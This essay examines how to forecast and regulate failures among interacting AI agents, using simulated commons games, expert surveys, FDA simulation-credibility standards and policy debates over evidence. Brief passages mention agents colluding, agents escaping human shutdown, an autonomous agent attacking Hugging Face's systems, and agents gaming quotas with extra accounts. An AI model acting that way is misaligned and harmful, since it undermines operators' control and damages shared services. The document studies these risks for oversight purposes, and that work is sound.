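Repetition soon becomes impractical for rare failures, because a tester would need almost 3,000 clean runs to get the limit down to one in a thousand. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend provoking failures, for example by cutting communication, withholding information or adding a malfunctioning agent. GovSim used this kind of test when it introduced a greedy newcomer.

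A provoked failure shows what can go wrong and gives engineers something to fix. Forecasting from it also requires estimating how often the provocation will occur. If a malfunctioning agent ruins half the groups it joins but joins only one group in a thousand, it will ruin one group in 2,000.

### Repairing the safety factor

Reid and colleagues allow for the gap between simulation and deployment more simply, by multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor, n. They limit the method to simulations of a specific real system. GovSim's lake does not represent any particular system, so the method is not meant for its failure rate.

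Even for a specific system, the estimate can exceed 100%, stays at zero after a simulation with no failures, and assumes that deployment is worse than the simulation. These faults are fairly easy to fix.

Applying the factor to the odds keeps the result below 100%. A rate of 53.8% has odds of 1.16. Doubling those odds gives a rate of 70%, and halving them gives 37%, so an analyst who does not know whether the rate will be higher or lower in deployment can report that range. If a simulation produced no failures, the analyst can start from the upper limit on the failure rate instead of zero. After 60 runs without a failure, that limit is 4.9%, and tripling its odds gives about 13%.

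None of these repairs supplies the right value of n, which has to be estimated by comparing simulations with what happened later. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, from simulation to an isolated test environment, then a pilot and finally monitored deployment, which would produce the necessary data. If a firm's agents failed in 10% of simulated runs and 4% of comparable pilot runs, the simulated odds of failure would have to be multiplied by 0.375 to match the pilot, so the simulation was too pessimistic. One comparison would be weak evidence about the next system, but a few dozen would show how large the errors in this type of simulation usually are, and in which direction.

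Until such comparisons exist, the factor has to be set by judgement. That is still better than quoting the simulated rate unchanged, which amounts to choosing n = 1 without giving a reason.

### What 272 experts expected

Forecasters can also ask experts. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 kinds of AI risk in a Delphi study. Participants in a Delphi study answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all.

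For each risk in their areas of expertise, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that existing practices continue and once assuming that governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

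The 109 experts who claimed expertise in multi-agent risks could rate that category. It covers conflict and collusion between agents, cascading failures, selection pressures, security weaknesses and a lack of shared information or trust. With pragmatic efforts in place, the panel's average probability of catastrophe from multi-agent risks was between 5% and 10%, since all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more and the five above 10% did not include multi-agent risks. Multi-agent risks were also not among the five most severe risks under existing practices.

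An average like this can hide wide disagreement. If nine experts in ten said 2% and the tenth said 80%, the average would be 9.8%, which none of them believed. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. They describe the averages as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies" and acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. The experts also chose to take part and rated their own fields, which may have raised the numbers further. Saeri and colleagues found their results broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but by that standard an estimate of 10% from the experts would be consistent with 1% from forecasters.

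The 109 experts' judgements are also not independent, because the experts read many of the same papers and, from the second round on, each other's comments. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, a plausible figure chosen for illustration, the formula for agents in a run would make the 109 judgements equivalent to about three independent ones. The size of the panel is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy. Sharing reasons can still improve the forecast, since an expert may learn of a mechanism or correct a misunderstanding.

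The risks also overlap. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a press release about the study, cautions against combining the probabilities into one figure. If all 24 risks were independent and each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 71%, a figure the experts never estimated.

Saeri and colleagues published five comments on multi-agent risks, and none of them cites an experiment, a simulation or a recorded incident. One expert fears that society will come to depend on millions of interacting agents and be unable to switch them off, and compares releasing them to releasing an invasive species. Another expects agents to coordinate faster than people can intervene. A third thinks multi-agent systems mainly make other risks worse and that transparency and controls can limit the damage. The other two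 discuss network providers' responsibility for authentication and the vulnerability of schools.

The researchers selected these comments for being representative, distinct, concrete and clear, so other experts may have cited experiments in comments that weren't published. Among the comments on other risks, one on misaligned AI refers to benchmarks and studies of how long a task AI systems can complete, and one on toxic content links to a news investigation. The published comments on multi-agent risks instead describe mechanisms, which can be good reasons for concern but do little to explain a figure between 5% and 10%.

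If AI agents in a commons game empty a simulated lake of fish, that should hardly change a forecast of the probability that AI will cause a million deaths. Emptying the lake is far from killing people on that scale, and the agents would probably do it whether or not such a catastrophe was coming, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The result is more relevant to a narrower question, such as how often firms' agents will exhaust a shared computing quota.

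### Making forecasts from games testable

Researchers use their games to make predictions about agent populations, but often without giving a probability or a date. Examples include Chong and colleagues' conditional prediction about the value of being different and the prediction implied by Johnson's charging-station advice. Because Johnson set the agents' starting demand himself, his simulation would have produced much the same result however real chargers behave, so the ratio is again close to 1.

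*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) a more testable kind of question, whether the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds. The median forecast was 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. People could argue over whether this counts as restricting an initial release, so even a question this specific needs a rule for deciding the answer.

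A comparable question about agents might cover 30 named firms whose agents share a computing quota. How many of them will record at least three outages in 2027 because their own agents requested more than the quota allowed? Before 2027, researchers would run a congestion game using each firm's model, prompt and status reports, and publish the results.

Suppose ten firms then had frequent outages and 20 did not, and agents had crowded one option in the games for nine of the ten and 12 of the 20. Those shares, 0.9 and 0.6, match the forecaster's guesses about the commons game, but they would be measurements. If the next firm's agents crowded one option in the game, the firm could multiply its own prior odds of frequent outages by 1.5, the ratio of the two shares, and would have some evidence for using that number.

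## Tests that regulators already apply to simulations

A firm that had measured its own likelihood ratio would still need to know whether the game was good enough to act on. Medical regulators face this question when a manufacturer submits a computer simulation alongside a physical test or in place of one. They assess the simulation for one stated purpose and ask for more evidence when a wrong answer would do more harm.

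### Question of interest, context of use and model risk

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains its approach for medical devices in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). This guidance extends V&V 40, a verification and validation standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 2018 and that is still current. ASME's *VVUQ 40.1* (2026) adds a worked example that identifies which size of a knee-implant part is most likely to fail, so that engineers can choose that size for fatigue tests.

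Pathmanathan (2024), an FDA scientist who presented the guidance in a webinar, describes nine steps. The first is to state the question of interest, which is the specific decision or concern the simulation should help settle. The question must be about the real world and fairly narrow. "Is the device safe?" is too broad, but a manufacturer could ask whether an implant will resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected load. "Do AI agents cooperate?" is also too broad. An operator could instead ask whether the eight agents on one of its servers will exhaust their daily quota in the first month.

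The second step is to state the context of use, which is the simulation's role in answering the question. The manufacturer describes what it is simulating, how it will use the output and what other evidence it will consider.

Step three is to assess model risk, the possibility that the simulation will lead to a wrong decision that harms someone. Model risk depends on how much the simulation influences the decision and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. Neither factor measures accuracy, so a crude simulation that hardly affects the decision can carry less model risk than an excellent one whose errors nothing else would catch before they affected a patient.

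The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance on AI in drug development, illustrates the difference with two invented examples. In the first, an AI model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose of a drug that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. Influence and consequence are both high, so the model risk is high. In the second, an AI system uses images to check whether vials contain the right amount of a drug. A wrong volume would also be serious, but the manufacturer measures a sample from every batch by other means. This lowers the AI system's influence, so the FDA rates the model risk as medium.

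The same simulation can therefore have two ratings. *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* considers two uses of a simulated plate for broken ribs. A wrong decision would have medium consequences in both, but the simulation has high influence on the decision in one and medium influence in the other. The researchers did every check to the stricter standard, then allowed a different margin of error for each use.

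### Checking a simulation against something real

The remaining steps cover the evidence. Verification checks whether the software carries out the intended calculations correctly. Validation checks the results against real-world observations. GovSim's code could pass every verification test, including one confirming that the fish population doubles as specified, and still provide no evidence about a server.

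For each kind of evidence, the manufacturer defines levels of rigour and picks one that suits the model risk. Pathmanathan gives the example of the number of physical samples used in a laboratory test to check the simulation. The lowest level is a single sample, the next is several but too few for statistics, and the highest is a statistically relevant number. GovSim has no samples on this scale, because all 240 of its runs are simulated.

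V&V 40 also includes two factors for what it calls applicability, which *Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents* lists with the others. They are the relevance of the quantity the simulation produces and the relevance of the validation tests to the context of use. Anyone using GovSim to predict outages would have to argue that the number of months until a lake is empty is relevant to how often a server fails, and find a validation test that resembles the server's work.

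The FDA recommends that manufacturers explain in advance why the evidence they plan to collect would be sufficient, and offers to comment on the plan. It also recommends that they explain afterwards whether the results are sufficient. Writing the first explanation makes it harder to dismiss a failed check once the results are in.

### The Aqua Book

The UK government has rules for any analysis that its departments use, including impact assessments, where a simulated failure rate might appear. In 2012, the Department for Transport cancelled a rail franchise competition because of errors in its modelling. Sir Nicholas Macpherson then reviewed government models, and the first Aqua Book, which set out the rules, appeared in 2015. The current edition, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), also covers AI and other "black box" models, whose workings people cannot easily see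 or understand.

The Government Analysis Function requires all analysis to have some formal assurance from a person independent of the analyst. The amount of assurance depends on the risk and complexity of the work. Like the FDA, the Function asks for less when an analysis is only one part of a broad evidence base. New methods need more, and confidence in them should grow as people test them repeatedly.

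Another of its factors is the reuse of existing work, which may need new checks that the original method, assumptions and data suit the new purpose. Piatti and colleagues built GovSim as a benchmark for comparing language models. An official who used its survival rates to set a quota would be using it for a different purpose and would have to make these checks, even if the original paper were sound in every respect.

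Officials should not tolerate a high risk of error. If further checks cannot reduce it, they have to consider dropping the analysis. If they keep it, the person who commissioned the work should fully understand the risk, and a footnote citing the GovSim paper would not be enough to explain it.

### When a US court accepts an agency's model

American agencies may have to defend their models in court, because federal judges can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary". Courts accept that models simplify, and they tend to defer to agencies on scientific predictions. But in *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA* (1983), the federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency must explain its model's assumptions and methods, and defend them fully if they are challenged.

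Most of the leading cases involve the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and several that it lost had problems similar to those with games between AI agents.

| Case | What the EPA did | Why it lost | Parallel in a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ohio v. EPA* (1986) | Used a pollution model to set limits for two power stations near Cleveland | It had not adequately checked the model at those sites | Nobody has compared the game with the deployment |
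| *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994) | Used a general model of how gases spread to classify a chemical as high-risk | The chemical is not a gas at ordinary temperatures | The game leaves out a limit that real agents have |
| *Columbia Falls Aluminum v. EPA* (1998) | Tested smelting waste under acidic conditions | Conditions at the real disposal site were alkaline, and the waste released more toxic material than the test predicted | Field records contradict the game |

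In the third case, the EPA knew about the discrepancy and kept the test. An agency that cited a commons game might have little trouble defending it at first, when no better evidence existed, but much more once operators had published a year of outage records.

In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court voted five to four to put an EPA pollution plan on hold. The EPA had worked out the plan's controls for 23 states together, but court rulings had since suspended it in 12 of them. The Court found that the EPA had probably not explained adequately why the same controls made sense for the remaining states. A rule based on an average failure rate could have the same weakness if the mix of agents changed.

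The Supreme Court also decided *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* that year, ending courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws. The decision left in place the more deferential review of agencies' factual findings, so the older rulings on models remain useful guides. Those rulings bind only agencies, so someone writing a risk report can cite a simulated game without having to defend it to anyone.

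### Rigour and reporting in tests of AI models

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (final version, 10 July 2025) is the closest thing to an official standard for AI experiments. Developers can sign it voluntarily as a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks. An appendix lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems among the model tendencies that can create such risks, so the code covers the subject of experiments like GovSim.

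Developers who sign the Code commit to rigorous model evaluations that are internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. An evaluation is reproducible if other people can get consistent results with the same materials.

A study can have one of these qualities without the others. GovSim's fishery did well on reproducibility, since Curvo and colleagues reran it and every model they retested passed or failed as before. The rerun didn't test external validity, because it kept the same differences between the simulated lake and a real resource.

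External validity is also harder to establish for a group of agents than for a single model, because a developer cannot test the agents from other companies that its own agents will meet. The Code partly allows for this by making evaluations one of five elements of risk analysis. The others are gathering information that does not depend on the model, modelling the risk, estimating it, and monitoring the model once it is on the market. A developer could use a commons game to decide what to monitor.

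No quality standards existed for these evaluations when Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) proposed criteria for them. Detailed advice has since appeared, mostly for other kinds of test. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* has specific recommendations for benchmarks and for studies of how much a model helps people with a task. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, mainly covers automated tests of what a model can do.

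STREAM, a reporting standard from 2025, is a good pattern for something similar on games. It covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, and comes with a three-page template for developers' reports. The aim is to let outsiders see what a test measured, how the testers ran it and how the results affected the developer's decisions. A template for games between agents could ask for:

- the exact model versions, prompts and software limits
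- the payoffs, and the results that random and purely selfish players would get
- the number of independent runs, and any runs that the researchers left out
- the agents' scores on a test of whether they understood the game
- every change of wording or layout that the researchers tried, with its effect
- the deployment, if any, that the game represents, and any comparison with it.

Most of this would fit on a page. Hammond and colleagues' readers would have learned from a row for GovSim that one sentence could change the outcome. But STREAM and templates modeled on it can only make a test easier to judge, and filling in the other items cannot make up for leaving the last one blank.

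### Predictions made before the results

The best example of how to fill in that item comes from research on people. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) aimed to predict with AI agents how humans would play games that nobody had played before. They started with an existing game where players request an amount of money and get a bonus for asking for exactly one unit less than their opponent. They gave GPT-4o prompts describing different depths of strategic reasoning, then chose the mix of prompts that best reproduced fewer than 200 human answers.

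Matching one set of answers is easy. Manning and Horton point out that an agent told to offer a random amount between $6 and $9 might perfectly imitate people sharing $20, but its offers would make no sense if there were only $5 to share. They therefore tested their prompts on other versions of the game. Prompts based on historical figures or Myers-Briggs personality types sometimes matched one version but failed on others.

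For the main test, they defined 883,320 new games by combining every option for features such as the range of choices and the size of the bonus. They drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one game each. They had filed their plan for the experiment beforehand (preregistration) and built the agents months before the games existed. In the average game, the agents gave 1.54 times as much probability to the choices people made as GPT-4o did without the special prompts. The ratio was 1.38 against the game-theoretic equilibrium and 1.48 against a standard theory of how people reason about each other.

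Because Manning and Horton drew the games at random, their estimate of the agents' accuracy also holds, within a margin of error, for the other 881,820 games on their list. It doesn't extend to games outside the list, or to markets or workplaces. The study concerns how people play a game at first, before they have had time to learn.

The same design would work with AI agents if researchers replaced the human answers with records of deployed behaviour. A cloud provider could extend the forecast of quota outages from 30 named firms to a random sample. Before the next quarter began, it would list every deployment in which a customer's agents share a computing quota, draw 200 at random, run the congestion game for each and file the estimated probability of an overload. Because the draw is random, the results would support a conclusion about the whole list, which results from 30 named firms could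 not.

The game would also need a benchmark, such as a simple forecast based on past rates. Suppose that forecast gives each of the 200 deployments a 20% chance of overloading its quota, and 40 of them do. The game gives 60 deployments it classes as risky a 50% chance each, and 30 of those overload. It gives the other 140 a 7% chance each, and 10 of those overload. On a geometric average per deployment, the game assigned only 1.12 times as much probability to the actual outcomes as the simple forecast did. Yet a provider that monitored the 60 risky deployments would have caught three quarters of the overloads while watching only 30% of its customers.

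A customer who learns that its agents will probably overload a quota may fix them, and the forecast will then look wrong because the customer acted on it. Manning and Horton's players never saw the predictions, so this problem did not arise there. The provider could keep its forecasts sealed when an overload would cause only a short delay. If an overload could hurt someone, the provider should warn the customer, even though this makes the experiment less clean.

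### One game, three decisions

The table applies the FDA's framework to a study like GovSim. The ratings are judgements, as they would be in a submission to the FDA.

| | Listing a risk | Choosing between two quota rules | Justifying a binding limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Can language-model agents exhaust a resource that they share? | Which rule would cause fewer outages among this operator's agents? | How much harm would a legal limit on agents' use of shared services prevent, and at what cost? |
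| Part the study plays | An example to go with an argument about incentives | The main evidence until a pilot | The only source for the failure rate |
| Model influence | Low | Medium | High |
| Consequence of a wrong decision | Low: planners look into a problem they don't have | Medium: outages continue until the operator changes the rule | High: many firms bear the cost of a useless limit, or the public relies on one that is too weak |
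| Model risk | Low | Medium | High |
| What the study supplies | More than 200 collapses under published rules | A way to try both rules on the same agents and resource | A possible cause of failure to investigate |
| What is missing | A statement that the resource was simulated, with the models and dates | The two rules, the operator's own agents and workload, and a pilot to confirm which rule is better | The failure rate among deployed agents, the harm per failure, the cost of the limit, a comparison with milder rules, and validation against independent data |

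For the first use, listing possible risks, a careful editor could supply the missing items in a minute by changing the wording. Omitting a real risk could be much more serious than listing a false one, and requiring a better study before a risk can be listed would make such omissions more common.

Part of the second comparison can be done without a language model. In GovSim's fishery, one rule might let each agent catch up to 10 tons a month, and another might divide half of the current stock equally among the agents. With five agents and a full lake, both rules allow the same catch. If a sixth agent joins, the first rule fails, while the second keeps the lake full. The second also copes better with a bad season. If the fish fail to reproduce once, 50 tons remain, and the first rule lets five agents take all of it the next month.

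A game with language-model agents is useful for questions that arithmetic can't answer. It could show whether agents get round the second rule, for example by registering extra accounts to get more shares, or whether they waste their allowance. An operator would have to test this with its own agents and should also confirm the result in a pilot, since sanctions that helped people cooperate in laboratory games had no effect at the Dutch trout pond.

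A regulator setting a binding limit would do better to rely on the game less, because more runs would not reveal the failure rate in deployment. It could estimate that rate from outage reports collected from firms and use the game only to help explain why the outages happen. The game's influence would then be low, as with the vials, and the model risk would drop from high to medium even though the game had not changed.

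### Do standards for implants suit language models?

One objection to applying these standards to simulated games between AI agents is that engineers wrote them for stable systems with known physics. A metal plate will obey the same equations next year, but agents' behavior can change when someone rearranges a status report. The FDA's device guidance covers only physics-based, mechanistic and other first-principles models, and excludes standalone machine learning. Pathmanathan adds that V&V 40 implicitly assumes a well-controlled laboratory test to compare the simulation with. Nobody has such a test for a population of agents from hundreds of firms.

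Regulators have extended the V&V 40 framework beyond physics-based models. In its 2025 draft guidance on AI, the FDA acknowledges that V&V 40 was meant for such models but adopts its concepts of question of interest, context of use and model risk. The FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), a final guidance agreed with regulators in other countries, uses an adapted version for methods that include agent-based models and machine learning. The European Medicines Agency adopted the same text in January 2026. *A Credibility Assessment Plan for an In Silico Model* applies V&V 40 to a simulation of how patients respond to new tuberculosis treatments. It sets a separate goal for each credibility factor, from low for the number of test samples to medium for relevance.

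Banks model borrowers and markets rather than physical systems. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, describes model outputs as inherently uncertain and expects banks, as part of good risk management, to check that a model applies to the decision it supports.

These examples answer half of the objection. The first three steps concern the decision, so they require no physics, and anyone citing a game in a report could complete them in an afternoon. They also match the evidence required to the stakes, so a weak study can be adequate for a list of risks. The other half stands. For high-risk uses, the framework calls for validation, and the FDA warns that independent data can be essential, but neither makes such data available.

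Agents that change also need repeated checks. The FDA's draft guidance on AI recommends maintaining a model's credibility throughout its life, because performance can shift as new kinds of data come in or the setting changes. An operator can retest its own agents after each change. To keep evidence current for a whole industry, a regulator would need firms to report their changes, a considerable burden to impose before anyone knows how often the failures occur.

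## How much evidence infrastructure and regulation need

People who work on AI policy disagree about when governments are justified in acting on incomplete evidence, for example by making firms report every change to their agents before anyone knows how often those agents fail. Much of the disagreement shrinks when they consider the burden of a particular measure, because a light precaution can be worth taking at a much lower probability of harm than a burdensome one.

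### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the problem an "evidence dilemma". Leading models improve from month to month, major laws take years, and evidence about new risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people unprotected. Outside research can't settle every question in time, partly because developers keep much of the relevant information private, including internal test results. Public benchmarks can also miss problems. In one study Bengio and colleagues cite, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models.

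*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by 17 researchers, argues that policies that commit a government heavily should require a high standard of evidence for the risk they address. The strongest case for this is that a mistaken rule wastes money, occupies officials who could have worked on a real problem, and may address the wrong cause. Penalties for greed, for example, would do so if the agents were merely short-sighted. Advocates of evidence-based policy also ask about marginal risk, meaning the harm that AI adds to what existing technology already does. Ordinary scripts also overload servers, so a regulator would want to know how much worse agents are.

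Governments can still act under this position. The 2024 article also calls for incident reporting, monitoring, and a plan that matches policy responses to different conditions. With such a plan, people who disagree about whether a danger will appear can still agree on how to respond if it does.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticise the article, arguing that the available evidence is a biased sample of the risks because companies decide which failures to disclose and researchers tend to study what they can easily measure. A record without failures can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke apart during its tenth launch in 1986, and nine flights without failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 28%.

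Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies called for more research in order to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a head of research at British American Tobacco who helped run the company's campaign and later broke with it, came to see a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

Casper and colleagues propose starting with rules that produce evidence. They distinguish process regulation, which governs how developers work, from substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI. In food regulation, for example, requiring nutrition labels regulates process, while banning an ingredient regulates substance. They accept that thin evidence can justify postponing a ban, but they see it as a reason to introduce reporting rules sooner. They list 15 such measures, including incident reporting and regular reports on how people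 use a model after its release. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025, only the EU had enacted either of these. Several jurisdictions have since developed incident-reporting frameworks, but Bengio and colleagues think it is too early to know how useful they are.

Both sides would demand more evidence for a ban than for a reporting rule, so they disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. But whether a rule regulates process or substance is only a rough guide to its cost. A cap on an agent's requests is substantive regulation and may cost almost nothing, while an independent audit of every group of agents is process regulation and could be very expensive. Casper and colleagues respond to complaints about burden by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already committed to the most demanding practices on the list. That is a fair response for the large developers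 they have in mind, but not for a small firm that runs three agents to handle its invoices.

### When a measure is worth its cost

A simple rule puts these considerations together. A measure is worth taking when

probability of failure × loss × share of the loss prevented > cost of the measure

Suppose, with invented numbers, that widespread failures among agents would cause a loss of 100 and that a measure would prevent half of it. If the measure costs 2, it is worth taking once the probability of failure exceeds 2/50, or 4%. If it costs 40, the threshold is 80%. A measure that costs more than 50 is not worth taking even if failure is certain.

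The forecaster who put the probability of widespread commons failures at 20% and then updated it after a game or field pilot can use the rule to see which decisions the results affect.

| Evidence | Forecast | Most that the measure should cost |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 20% | 10 |
| The game's resource collapses | 27% | 13.6 |
| The game's resource survives | 6% | 2.9 |
| The pilot's resource collapses | 67% | 33.3 |
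| The pilot's resource survives | 5% | 2.6 |

A collapse in the game changes the decision only for measures that cost between 10 and 13.6. A measure that costs 2 is worth taking whatever the results of the game or the pilot, and one that costs 40 is not worth taking under any of them.

Some disputes about standards of evidence are probably about the size of the loss. An official who puts the loss at 1,000 needs a probability of only 8% to accept the measure that costs 40, and a commons game gives no information about how much a real outage would cost. The rule is also hard to apply to catastrophes. A one-in-a-million chance of losing a trillion dollars would justify spending up to a million dollars to remove it, but nobody can estimate such a small probability well, and a tenfold error changes the budget tenfold. Governments may also reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid a disaster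 they could not recover from.

### Acting now or waiting for a pilot

Waiting for a pilot is worthwhile if it could change the decision and the harm in the meantime is small. Suppose a measure costs 8 a year, any losses would be spread evenly over the year, and a pilot takes three months. At a probability of 20%, adopting the measure for the whole year prevents an expected loss of 10, so the net benefit is 2.

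The forecaster gives the pilot's resource a 24% chance of collapsing (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1). If it collapses, the forecast rises to 67%, and using the measure for the remaining nine months prevents an expected loss of 25 at a cost of 6. If it survives, the measure is no longer worth its cost.

| Plan | Expected net benefit, before the cost of the pilot |
|---|---|
| Adopt the measure for the year without a pilot | 2.0 |
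| Wait, and adopt it only if the pilot's resource collapses | 4.6 |
| Adopt it now, and drop it if the pilot's resource survives | 5.1 |

The best of these plans is to adopt the measure now and keep the option to drop it, but this is possible only if the measure is reversible. If adoption is permanent, waiting is better unless the pilot costs more than about 2.6. The agents in the pilot also have to work without the measure, because it could prevent the failures that the pilot is meant to detect.

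Shared technical standards are much harder to withdraw than a cap on requests, which an operator can remove by changing one setting. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) explains this using the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell one another where to send internet traffic. Any network can announce a false route, and in 2008 a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally took it offline worldwide. Networks have been slow to adopt a version with verifiable routes because much of the benefit comes only once many of them have switched. A badly designed identifier for AI agents could last just as long. Infrastructure may therefore need more evidence than regulation where it is harder to undo, even though it sounds milder.

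The harm can also be irreversible. Unlike a server overload, which passes in minutes, a leak of medical records can't be undone. Chan and colleagues suggest building ways to roll back an agent's actions, as banks already do with fraudulent payments. This would reduce the loss from a failure rather than its probability. They warn that easy rollbacks could also make developers and users less careful, and propose insurance premiums or deductibles to discourage this.

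### What supports the measures on offer

Chan and colleagues use the term agent infrastructure for systems outside the agents that shape how they interact, as traffic lights do for drivers. They support their proposals mostly with analogies and possible uses, and take no position on which should come first. That is reasonable for a research agenda, but they don't estimate how much of the loss each measure would prevent, which the decision rule requires.

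An **agent identifier** would give each running copy of an agent a unique label, possibly linked to the person or firm responsible for it. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) supports the idea with hypothetical cases, such as an agent that malfunctions and floods several services with requests. A service can already revoke that agent's access, but the agent can then move to another.

A real incident strengthens the case by showing that victims can struggle to trace an agent. According to *Who Owns This Agent* (2026), Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, contained an autonomous attack on its systems but could not tell from the traffic whose agent was responsible. OpenAI had separately noticed unusual activity in one of its own evaluations, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected. Identifiers might not solve this problem, since an agent that breaks into a system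 may not present its label. Official work on them is at an early stage. In a draft titled *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), the US standards agency NIST asks industry and government how organisations should identify and control agents, as Biometric Update reports in *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

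**Rate limits and quotas** have stronger support, because arithmetic can show whether they are tight enough, as it did for a cap on catches in GovSim. Chan and colleagues propose separate channels for agent traffic, so that a service can shut out malfunctioning agents without shutting out people, and suggest that looser rate limits could attract agents to those channels. Looser limits might make agents easier to monitor but worsen crowding, so a service that adopts this idea should still cap total traffic on the channel.

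For monitoring, governments draw heavily on companies' experience. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends releasing agents gradually and then monitoring them continuously. It also suggests tracking how often human supervisors overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. A supervisor who approves every plan within a second is probably not reading them. The May 2026 version incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies and includes case studies from firms such as Tencent and the bank OCBC. Case studies show a practice is workable, but they are weaker evidence that it prevents failures, because companies volunteer them and may prefer to share their successes.

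Incident reporting could provide a count of failures among deployed agents, which games cannot. Chan and colleagues point out that a company may never see the harm its agent does to someone else's agent, so the people and agents affected need a way to report it. They cite precedents such as confidential reporting in aviation, and warn that spurious reports could overwhelm the system.

To turn a count of incidents into a failure rate, however, a regulator would need to know how many groups of agents were running and how many incidents went unreported. If firms report overloads in 30 out of 1,000 groups in a year, the reported rate is 3%, but if they report only one affected group in five, the true rate is 15%. To estimate underreporting, the regulator should check a random sample of the firms that reported nothing.

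Official advice on **pre-deployment tests** has come out before the methods are settled. Singapore's framework asks organisations to test agents across their whole workflow and together as a multi-agent system, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood explains in *Launch of New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. MDDI, the country's digital ministry, said in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that IMDA was still developing guidelines for testing agentic applications, so organisations had to begin designing tests without them.

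The most restrictive advice concerns **limits on deployment**. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad access. Until evaluation methods mature, they recommend "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

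The agencies illustrate the danger of interacting agents with an invented scenario. A small flaw makes agents keep replanning and handing tasks to one another until they strain the system's resources, and other agents then accept made-up results as true. The scenario describes a plausible mechanism but gives no failure rate. That may be enough for an organisation to hold off on using interacting agents if it can do the work another way, since it loses little by waiting and can change its mind later. A law imposing the same limit on everyone would need much more evidence, because it would also stop firms whose agents do valuable work safely.

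The table suggests how much evidence each measure needs at two levels of commitment.

| Measure | Enough for a voluntary trial | Needed before making it compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | A real case in which investigators could not trace an agent | Trials in which identifiers speed up investigations, including when agents hide or fake them |
| Rate limits and quotas | A calculation of how many requests the service can handle | Data on how much useful work the limits would block |
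| Monitoring | A plausible failure that someone could catch in time | Tests in which monitors catch deliberately planted failures at a reasonable cost |
| Incident reporting | A lack of field data | A clear definition of an incident and an estimate of the work involved in reporting it |
| Pre-deployment multi-agent tests | Several agents that depend on the same resource | Evidence that the results predict failures in use |
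| Limits on deployment | A severe possible loss and another way to do the work | Failure rates and losses in deployment, and evidence that milder measures are not enough |

### Comparing designs without knowing the failure rate

A game can help an operator choose between designs even if it provides little evidence about how often they will fail in use. If two designs cost the same and one prevents more of the loss, that one is better at any probability of failure above zero. Suppose the more effective design costs 1 more and prevents 60% of a loss of 100, while the other prevents 50%. The more effective design is worth the extra cost if the probability of failure exceeds 10%. The operator then only has to judge whether the probability is above 10%, which is much easier than estimating it exactly.

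If a server can handle 100 requests a minute and 20 agents each try to send 10 a minute when busy, a limit of 5 requests a minute per agent makes overload impossible but slows every busy agent down. With a limit of 10, the server overloads only when more than ten agents are busy at once. If each agent is busy one minute in five, independently of the others, this happens about once every 30 hours. But if a shared alert makes all 20 agents busy together one minute in a hundred, the server overloads about 14 times a day.

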